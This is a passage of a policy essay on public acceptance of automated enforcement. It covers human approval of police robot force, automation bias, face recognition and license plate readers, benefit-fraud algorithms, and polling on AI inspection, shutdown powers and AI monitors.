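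Participants preferred the closely involved official largely because they expected more accurate results, but expected accuracy did not explain why they disliked the algorithm acting alone. This suggests a moral objection to leaving humans out, which is more consistent with the reasons people give for opposing autonomous weapons than with their choices between two drones.

In courts, a human may have to do very little for people to see a decision involving an algorithm as fair. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants assessed the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They thought an algorithm deciding alone was less fair than a human judge, but the difference vanished when a judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even briefly. The researchers warn of "human-washing",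 in which a token human makes a flawed system look fair.

The participants in 2023 were harder to satisfy, since they rated the official who usually relied on the algorithm well below the one who always did their own analysis. The descriptions may explain the difference, because a judge who briefly reviews every case still does some analysis, whereas the official in the 2023 experiment often did none.

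Human review also reassures some groups more than others. Among Black liberals, the judge's review closed only part of the gap. In the 2023 experiment, Black participants rated the procedures as fairer than other participants did, but that sample came from a website for paid tasks and was 63 percent male. Another experiment that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite found that Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a traffic officer when a photograph suggested that the police force had few Black officers. An officer's approval is a poor safeguard for people who expect that officer to be biased.

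A successful result and a good explanation also make automated decisions more acceptable. In the experiment in *Artificial fairness?*, about 640 people read about a police decision made by either an officer or an algorithm. They thought the officer's decision more trustworthy and less biased. Yet those who read about the algorithm were afterward slightly more supportive of police using algorithms, by about 0.19 standard deviations, especially if the decision had turned out well. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, found that reasons tailored to the individual case largely removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions.

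People pay less attention to whether an agency can use its tools properly. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues asked 4,200 Americans about police AI, randomly varying the agency and whether it had the necessary resources and expertise. People trusted their local sheriff with the tools more than they trusted the FBI, but resources and expertise made no difference. If the public doesn't notice whether oversight has staff and money, an agency has little political reason to provide them.

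### When a robot advises police to use force

The experiments above concern predictions and court rulings. *Who guards the guards with AI-driven robots?* (Hohensinn, Willems and colleagues, 2024, *Public Management Review*) is about police violence. Participants judged how ethical it was for police to arrest a passer-by violently. The police were either following an AI robot's advice or had no such advice, and the passer-by was either innocent or a terrorist.

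The researchers used neutralization theory, which criminologists developed in the 1950s to explain how young offenders excuse what they do. An offender may claim, for instance, that the victim deserved it ("denial of victim") or that nobody was really hurt ("denial of injury").

People found violence more acceptable against a terrorist than against an innocent passer-by, but they also found violence against the passer-by more acceptable when police had followed the robot's advice. Participants excused it by denying that the passer-by was a victim or had been injured. The robot's advice can't have made the arrest hurt less, so they were excusing the same violence because a machine had recommended it.

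Researchers have found the opposite for judges. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, a review, reports that when a sentence turns out to be a mistake, people blame a judge who used AI advice more than one who did not. People may expect judges to think for themselves and police to act on whatever information they get. If so, requiring human approval would make a judge more answerable to the public and might make a police commander less so.

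### Why people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation when one's own judgment or other evidence should have led to a different decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes 1999 research in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. A person can therefore fail as a safeguard by accepting bad advice or by no longer looking for problems the machine missed.

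Deference also affects decisions about killing. In simulations, people judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian and decided whether to kill it, then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, but when it did, people reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell sharply.

Time pressure is one cause. In 2003 an American Patriot missile system mistook a British jet near the Iraq-Kuwait border for an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide and shot the jet down, killing both airmen. A large caseload has the same effect as a short deadline. In a University of Michigan article, Ben Green, who studies algorithms and fairness there, says overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025).

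Overseers also often have poor information. With live facial recognition, software picks a face out of a crowd and an officer then decides whether to stop the person. Sociologists quoted by Computer Weekly argue that the officer is interpreting a computer's suggestion rather than acting on their own suspicion. The officer sees a face the software has already marked as suspicious and usually knows nothing else about the person.

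Better explanations may not do much to reduce over-reliance on a machine's recommendations. In a parole experiment with 48 people, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that participants agreed with the AI 58.9 percent of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6 percent with them. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few participants, the figures are compatible with a true drop of up to about 6.6 points. The measure also counted agreement with correct recommendations, which isn't over-reliance.

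Fear of blame is another cause. A commander who rejects a recommendation to use force will have to explain why she ignored the software if an officer is then killed. If she approves it and an innocent man is hurt, she can say she followed the system, and the police violence experiment suggests that the public may partly accept that excuse. A cautious commander would then have a personal reason to approve the recommendation.

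People don't always defer. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) analyzed a field experiment in which a judge received risk scores for people awaiting trial. In the preliminary data, the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers, participants were more likely to trust a recommendation when it matched their own judgment. Officers who do this aren't deferring to the machine, but they also won't learn from it when it is right and they are wrong.

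### Green's argument against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 40 such policies and finds that they assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, while research suggests that they mostly can't. Green argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. They also let agencies and vendors escape responsibility, because they can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

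Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the decision is suitable for one and that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. California's AB 481 already requires a public vote on police equipment, but it doesn't require evidence that an officer's approval would prevent mistakes. San Francisco's supervisors saw no such evidence before they voted to let three commanders authorize a robot to kill.

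The court experiments with 7,651 people, published four years later, strongly support Green's claim about legitimacy. If a brief review satisfies the public as well as a thorough one, an agency can win public acceptance without improving its control over the machine.

Green's critics mostly accept the evidence but think that oversight can improve. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that oversight needs trained people with assigned roles and should be judged by how much it reduces harm. They describe three layers, in which one person checks individual decisions as they happen, others look for patterns across many decisions and redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce the rules. Much of the evidence against oversight concerns a lone person checking one output at a time, so it doesn't show that all three layers together would fail. But Gaube and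 colleagues have not tested their framework.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, is closer to Green's view. It calls the European Union's rules on oversight "at best, empirically naïve" and says that human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate. But it also cites successes, including one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault caused a tool to show staff wrong risk scores for children who might be suffering abuse. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had their own information about each family, whereas an officer looking at a facial recognition alert often lacks such information about the person flagged.

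Accuracy is also a poor test of a veto over force. Suppose software recommends force 100 times and is right in 90 cases. A supervisor who vetoes half of the ten bad recommendations and a tenth of the 90 good ones prevents five wrongful uses of force and blocks nine justified ones. Total errors rise from 10 to 14. But blocking justified force often only makes officers wait longer or try something else. If one wrongful use of force is as bad as two wrongful vetoes, the supervisor does slightly more good than harm. During a shooting, when delay can be fatal, the same vetoes could do more harm than good.

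Green's objection is weaker for the machines disputed so far, since most had no software recommending force. Dallas's police chief, for example, had no algorithm to defer to. Someone who approves a remote-controlled robot's use of force may still defer to the tactical team that proposed it, but commanders faced that problem long before police had robots.

### Approving a robot's use of force in a standoff

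Requiring human approval is more than a formality if the person approving has enough time, good information and real authority to refuse, there is a record of the decision, and a named person is accountable for the result. Gaube and colleagues include versions of most of these conditions, and warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

In the earlier hypothetical case, a man with a rifle has fired through his apartment door. Police have sent in a robot that carries pepper spray, a camera and a speaker. Its software monitors him and recommends when to spray, and a lieutenant in a van outside must approve each use.

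| Condition | Approval as a formality | Approval that could stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She has ten seconds to answer | She can take as long as she needs, and no answer means no spray |
| Information | A still image with a box around his hand and the words "92% threat" | Live video and sound, the negotiator's account, and the software's error rate in similar rooms |
| Authority to refuse | She must justify a refusal to her captain, but not an approval | She must give a reason either way |
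| Record | The log contains the word "approved" | The log contains what she saw, what the software recommended, and when and why she decided |
| Named person | "The command post" approved it | Her name is on the decision and the chief's is on the policy |

The lieutenant's information matters most if the negotiator, speaking through the robot, has just told the man to push his rifle away. The man reaches for the rifle, and the software recommends spraying him. A lieutenant who sees only the still image would probably approve, but one who heard the negotiator would know that he might be surrendering. She could also write down her own view before seeing the software's recommendation. Researchers have tested similar measures, which make people think before they see or accept a machine's advice, and *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes them as a way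 to reduce overreliance.

A siege allows more time for a human decision than most police work does. Officers in Dallas negotiated for about two hours, and a lieutenant handling one standoff doesn't face the caseload that leads people to approve requests without scrutiny. But the man might suddenly run for the door with his rifle, leaving her only a second or two. To prepare for that, police might want her to approve force in advance, so that the robot sprays him if he picks up the rifle. Like the California man who wired a pistol to his garage door, she would be deciding about a situation that hadn't happened yet, and the robot would decide whether it had. An approval requirement that allows this would permit a machine to use force autonomously.

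Distance could also affect her judgment. People judge killing differently when they do it from a distance, and the blog Duck of Minerva compared a remote-controlled police robot to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to kill one person to save several. It also raised the question of whether stress would make officers more willing to use robots lethally. The lieutenant should therefore talk to the officers at the door as well as watch the screen.

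A record is useful only if somebody checks it. If a department's supervisors had approved the software's last 200 recommendations, the software could be excellent, or the supervisors might not be reading them. Inserting a few deliberately wrong recommendations into training would help show which. Airport security does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray screens. Robots will probably use force in very few standoffs, so a department would learn more from these drills than from its records.

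Naming the person responsible for a decision discourages carelessness, but it can also make the lieutenant a scapegoat. If the chief bought software that performs badly in dark rooms and never told her about the problem, she shouldn't be the only one held responsible. San Francisco's abandoned policy did well at identifying who would be responsible, but it was much less specific about what its three commanders would need to know.

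None of the five conditions gives the man a say. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that it matters whether the person subject to a decision can understand, question and change it, as well as whether the official judges soundly. In the standoff, that would mean warning him through the robot's speaker before spraying and letting the lieutenant hear his answer.

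## What does the police record predict for AI tools that enforce rules or oversee other AI?

Most machines that enforce rules never touch anyone. A camera photographs a speeding car, or software flags a benefit claim as suspicious, and someone gets a fine or a demand for money. The ten disputes scored earlier were all about robots and drones, so these tools are a useful test of the explanations for those disputes.

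If dread drives refusals, the public should mostly accept tools that can't injure anyone. If perceived control matters, people should object most to tools that they can't avoid and that nobody answerable to them can restrain. The table applies both ideas to four tools that governments already use.

| Tool | Dread predicts | Result | Control predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Cities soon drop their bans | Contradicted | People resist live scanning of crowds more than searches for one suspect | Supported |
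| License plate readers | Cities keep them when they vote | Contradicted | Drivers object because they can't avoid the cameras or limit who uses the data | Supported |
| Traffic cameras | Voters keep them | Contradicted | Voters keep them, because careful drivers can avoid fines | Contradicted |
| Benefit-fraud algorithms | They start with little public opposition | Supported | The people they accuse object early | Supported |

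Anyone writing these predictions now already knows the results, so this test is easier than a real forecast. Even so, predictions based on dread are wrong three times out of four.

### Face recognition

Police use face recognition either to compare a suspect's photo with a database or to check everyone who passes a camera in a public place against a watch list.

In 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition. Boston, New Orleans and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020, and the next year Virginia stopped most local police from using it without the legislature's permission. Cities soon reversed their refusals of robot dogs and drones, so the dread explanation predicts that they would reverse these bans too. New Orleans and Virginia did loosen their rules in 2022, but Boston, Portland and most of the other cities with bans do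 not seem to have repealed them.

Police practice may differ from the written rules. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network for about two years, although the city council had allowed only searches for particular suspects.

Detroit kept its facial recognition software despite a widely known wrongful arrest. In January 2020, its police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches after the software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a shoplifter. That September, the city council renewed the software contract by six votes to three. A 2024 legal settlement bars Detroit police from arresting anyone based on a match alone.

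The control explanation does better. Nobody can opt out of a camera that checks everyone on a street, and the European Union's AI Act treats live face recognition much more strictly than searches of recorded images. Since February 2025, police in the EU may use it in public only to find missing people, victims of certain crimes, or suspects in serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use first. Britain is an exception, because police there scan crowds from vans without a statute written for the purpose.

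YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 adult U.S. citizens, found that 43 percent supported banning police from using face recognition, 35 percent opposed a ban and 22 percent were unsure. When YouGov asked about the government tracking someone's face in public, 52 percent accepted it only if that person was under investigation for a crime, and 26 percent never accepted it. The answers about emails and financial transactions were nearly the same. Americans therefore don't seem to find face recognition more frightening than these other kinds of surveillance, and most want the government to have a reason before it watches someone.

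### License plate readers

A license plate reader photographs every passing car and records its plate, the place and the time. Software compares the plate with a list of wanted vehicles, and officers can search the records later. The best-known seller is Flock Safety. Percival (2026) reports in *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* that Flock's cameras feed a database that police can search nationwide.

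| Place | Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Portland, Maine | June 2026 | Council | Turned off seven cameras and ended the contract |
| Fort Wayne, Indiana | August 2026 | Council, 8–0 | Stopped using the cameras |
| Dallas | September 2026 | Council | Kept paying for 300 cameras |
| Albany, California | September 2026 | Council | Refused a smaller replacement contract |
| League City, Texas | November 2026 | Voters, 54% to 46% | Rejected the cameras |
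| San Diego | November 2026 | Council, unanimous | Ended the contract |

San Diego is the hardest case to explain by dread. Its council voted unanimously in July 2026 to accept a robotic tactical vehicle for the police, and four months later, also unanimously, to switch off Flock cameras. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that several members changed their position around the time it emerged that an officer may have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence. Opposition had already been building. McWhinney's *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* (2026) reports that a council committee unanimously advanced the cancellation in October.

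Opponents objected to what officers and agencies might do with the records. Percival reports that several Texas police departments have arrested officers or opened investigations over alleged misuse. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that Albany residents worried particularly about immigration enforcement. Drones from another manufacturer might have passed in Minneapolis, but Albany's council refused a contract with a different vendor, Motorola, even though it would have reduced the number of cameras.

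These complaints fit the control explanation, because a city that shares its records can no longer limit who searches them. But distrust of the police would also explain them, so it is difficult to separate the two explanations here.

Defenders of the dread explanation could answer that a plate reader can lead to force. In *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* (Feder, 2026), a journalist describes how four police cars wrongly boxed him in. His city dropped Flock three months later. But the force in such a stop comes from officers, and a wanted list on paper could lead to the same mistake.

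League City's vote on license plate cameras helps show whether opponents speak for a majority, which hearings can't do. The city is a Houston suburb in a strongly Republican county, with no conflict over policing like the one in Minneapolis. Its council put an advisory question on the November ballot about whether police should "continue using" the cameras, and promised to act on the result. The unofficial count was 25,436 against and 21,673 in favor. Spurs (2026), in *League City to remove Flock license plate cameras*, reported the next day that the city was moving to end the program.

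In that vote, League City's voters removed a program that was already running, which also counts against the idea that people become attached to machines their police have. York, Maine, voted on its Flock cameras too. Writing for EFF, Lipton (2026) describes the November results as an overwhelming rejection in *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box*, although League City's margin was only eight points.

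Other cities have kept their cameras. Dallas's council refused to cut the funding despite public opposition (Brown, 2026, *Dallas City Council rejects proposal to end Flock camera funding*). Denver's council unanimously rejected a contract extension in May 2025, but the mayor kept the cameras running through extensions that did not need a council vote. Thousands of police agencies use Flock, and a quiet renewal rarely makes the news, so the cancellations show that an unarmed camera can lose a vote but not how often it does. *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract* (Green, 2026) describes weeks of study and public comment before the vote there, which most renewals probably don't get. South Portland's program had seven cameras (Richie, 2026, *South Portland will stop using Flock cameras*) and was much smaller than San Diego's or Dallas's, so size doesn't seem to decide the outcome.

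### Traffic cameras

Speed cameras and red-light cameras should be the easiest machines for the public to accept, because they are familiar, they can't injure anyone, and a driver can avoid a fine by slowing down. They also seem to save lives. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found that cities that turned off their red-light cameras had about 30 percent more fatal red-light crashes than they would have had with the cameras on.

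American voters have repeatedly removed photo enforcement cameras, including in Houston in 2010, Cleveland in 2014 and Tucson in 2015. In November 2026, 61 percent of Arizona's voters approved Proposition 319, which restricts the cameras statewide, according to ABC15's *Arizona voters will decide the future of photo enforcement cameras* (2026). Cities such as Mesa can now keep their cameras only if their voters agree. Wong (2026) reported in *2026 Election* that the campaign set privacy rights against safety at intersections.

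Tucson's council had until the end of the year to sign a camera contract or lose the option. It declined in early December, citing low public support (Cree, 2026, *Tucson City Council votes down potential return of speed cameras*).

Both explanations fail here. One reason may be suspicion about money, because camera fines earn revenue for the city and often for the company that runs the cameras. In Chicago, a city official went to prison for taking bribes from a red-light camera company. Another reason is that nearly everyone drives, so the cameras can fine most voters.

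Acceptance of traffic cameras is more common where voters don't decide directly. New York's state legislature let New York City run its school-zone speed cameras around the clock starting in 2022. But voters in a few cities have chosen to keep cameras, as they did in East Cleveland, Ohio, in 2011.

Red-light cameras have done better in surveys than in elections. In 14 large cities with long-running camera programs, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that about two-thirds of drivers supported them. Surveys include people who don't care much about the issue, while a ballot campaign gives angry drivers a reason to turn out and an argument to use on their neighbors. Polls on controlling AI may overstate support in the same way.

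### Algorithms that accuse people of benefit fraud

From 2016 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid. The tax office knew what someone had earned in a year, but benefits depended on income in each two-week period, so the software divided the year's income by 26.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits for the second half. The software would assume she had earned A$1,000 every two weeks all year, so she would seem to have hidden A$13,000. The government would demand money back unless she could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

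Under the scheme, the government wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. It conceded in court in November 2019 that such a debt was unlawful, and it later repaid more than A$700 million. In 2023 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel".

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Its risk-scoring software rated parents without Dutch nationality as higher risk. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefits back over small errors such as a missing signature, and these demands ruined many families. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

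If dread drives public opposition, these tools should face little resistance at first, because they involve no weapon and no frightening images. That happened in the Netherlands, where parliament passed the law behind the fraud-detection system SyRI with hardly any debate. A court in The Hague stopped SyRI in 2020 because it violated the right to private life.

The control explanation predicts that people accused by the software will object early, since they can't refuse it. Australians were sharing their stories online within months of Robodebt's expansion, and the Australian and Dutch ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against the government, criticized their countries' schemes in 2017. But both schemes continued for about two more years. Australia's governing coalition won the May 2019 election while Robodebt was still running, and the Dutch prime minister's party again won the most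 seats two months after his government resigned.

Only a minority of people claim these benefits in a given year, and many other voters have little sympathy for people the government calls cheats. This may explain why Australia's voters tolerated a harmful tool that claimants couldn't avoid, while Arizona's voters restricted a fairly safe one that drivers could avoid. Public resistance seems to depend on how many voters expect the machine to be used on them. The same idea fits the tear-gas drones in Haryana and Gaza, and the 2014 survey in which Americans preferred drones that flew far from their homes.

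The public can be involved before a city adopts a tool. Amsterdam spent years designing a fairer algorithm to check welfare applications and consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who opposed it. The city dropped the project after a pilot in 2023, when the algorithm proved biased and no better than its caseworkers.

### Who do people want to control AI?

Some tools enforce rules on AI systems and their makers instead of on the public. The three kinds that have come up most often are automated monitors that watch what an AI system or its users do and raise an alarm, powers to shut a system down, and outside inspection of AI developers. Hardly any voters have had the chance to accept or refuse one, so the evidence comes from polls.

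| Prediction | It fails if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most people support outside inspection of AI developers, even if it slows them down | Polls that mention the cost find no majority | Supported |
| People agree on a limit for AI but split by party once a poll names who sets it | The parties answer alike | Supported |
| Support for a shutdown power falls when a poll names who holds it | Support is the same for every holder | Untested |
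| People oppose monitors that read their own conversations with AI | Most users accept them | Untested |
| People trust an AI monitor less if no person reviews its alarms | Human review makes no difference | Untested |

These tools have an advantage that police robots lacked, because they restrain AI, which many people already fear. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 percent said so in an October poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow AI development but not stop it.

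Inspection has the most public support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. An inspector of AI companies is more like the city council that decides whether police may fly a drone than like the drone itself. The inspector oversees companies whose leaders 74 percent of the same respondents trusted little or not at all.

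The 86 percent figure probably overstates how well such a proposal would do in a campaign. More than 80 percent of Americans typically tell pollsters they support background checks on all gun buyers, but when Maine voted in 2016 on extending checks to private sales, 52 percent voted no. AI companies would have as much reason to spend money against a strict inspection law as gun owners' groups had in Maine.

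Most adults polled also want a human to control weapons. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted in February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, found that 79 percent of adults thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Only 21 percent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent wanted research without deployment. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned in March by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 72 percent supported requiring human approval before a military AI system could take a life.

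Human approval may not satisfy everyone, however. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier poll from March, found 51 percent opposed to the military using AI to select targets and 36 percent in favor. The question didn't mention whether a person would approve the targets, so some opponents may have pictured a machine that also fires.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

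A dispute in early 2026 tested what happens when a company tries to enforce such a limit. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a $200 million contract with the U.S. Defense Department but refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded broader access by late February, and when Anthropic declined, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

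Three polls asked about the dispute or the principle behind it within about two weeks.

| Poll | Question | Closer to the company | Closer to the government | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, February 25 | May AI companies restrict how the military uses their products? | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, March 6–8 | What should the government do if a company refuses? | 41% (negotiate limits) | 28% (force the company or ban it) | 31% |
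| Change Research, March 8–12 | Should the company or the military decide? | 42% | 17% | 41%, including 23% for a compromise |
| Change Research, March 8–12 | Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% | 31% | 21% unsure |

The company's side leads in every row, but the margin depends on the wording. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) told respondents that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse, which is how the company would describe them. The polls were also taken early in the dispute, when 56 percent of Morning Consult's respondents had heard little or nothing about it.

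In a Morning Consult poll, 81 percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans said a human should always make the final decision about lethal force. When a Change Research poll named Anthropic and Hegseth, 78 percent of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 62 percent of Republicans sided with Hegseth. Anthropic was defending a version of the limit that both parties supported, but the question had become who should set it.

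Some voters sided with the Pentagon on the principle that a company shouldn't dictate how its customers use its products. "You don't get to dictate foreign policy," one told Change Research, comparing Anthropic to a fork company that forbids customers to use its forks right-handed. Skydio's chief executive had made a similar argument about armed drones. Someone could accept this argument and still want Congress to ban autonomous weapons, and several respondents did ask for congressional rules.

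### Who holds the switch?

Police robots met more resistance when residents distrusted the police, so public support for a power to shut down AI probably depends on who holds it. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that people's trust in an institution can substitute for confidence in its AI. They found almost no studies of public attitudes to artificial general intelligence, for which a shutdown power would matter most.

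No single institution has broad public support to make decisions about AI. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, 22 percent chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14 percent the military and 14 percent AI companies, while 25 percent weren't sure. In a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 60 percent had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them. That distrust may not extend to the government switching off a company's AI product, so the prediction remains untested.

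In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in the same month that he vetoed the ban on armed robots. In both cases one official blocked a limit that the legislature had approved, so the SB 1047 veto is poor evidence of what the public wanted.

### When the monitor watches the user

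Automated monitors may be the least popular of the three because many of them watch people. A company that wants to know whether someone is using its AI to plan an attack has to examine what users type. Such a monitor is more like a license plate reader, which records thousands of innocent drivers to find one suspect. In the YouGov survey, 55 percent of respondents accepted government monitoring of private social media messages only during a criminal investigation, and 29 percent did not accept it at all. Respondents also thought, by 62 to 20 percent, that technology companies had a greater obligation to protect customers' privacy than to help the government fight crime and terrorism.

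Apple's experience suggests that a sympathetic purpose may not be enough to get an automated enforcement tool adopted. In 2021 it announced software that would check photos on iPhones for known images of child sexual abuse before they were uploaded to iCloud. Privacy advocates warned that governments could make the company search for other things, and Apple dropped the plan the next year. Organized critics had influence here, but there was no public vote, so it is unclear what most iPhone owners wanted.

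Public opinion might shift with the case people have in mind, as it did with pepper-spray drones. OpenAI faced criticism in 2025 when it disclosed that it scans conversations and may tell the police about imminent threats to others. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, Canadian officials criticized the company for not alerting the police when it banned the shooter's account months earlier.

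Americans may worry about misuse enough to accept some of this monitoring. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. Monitoring users addresses the more common concern but reduces respondents' own privacy. Monitoring only what AI agents do intrudes less on users, but pollsters do not seem to have asked people to choose between the two.

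Using AI to oversee other AI raises a separate doubt, because someone who distrusts one machine may see no reason to trust a second. The nearest evidence is Quinnipiac's March poll, in which respondents imagined an AI tool proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3 percent would rely on the AI alone, 14 percent on a human alone, and 81 percent wanted both. If people feel the same way about AI monitors, they will want a person to review the alarms even when the software is better at spotting problems. But a scan concerns the respondent's own body, and people might care much less about who checks the work of a company's coding software.
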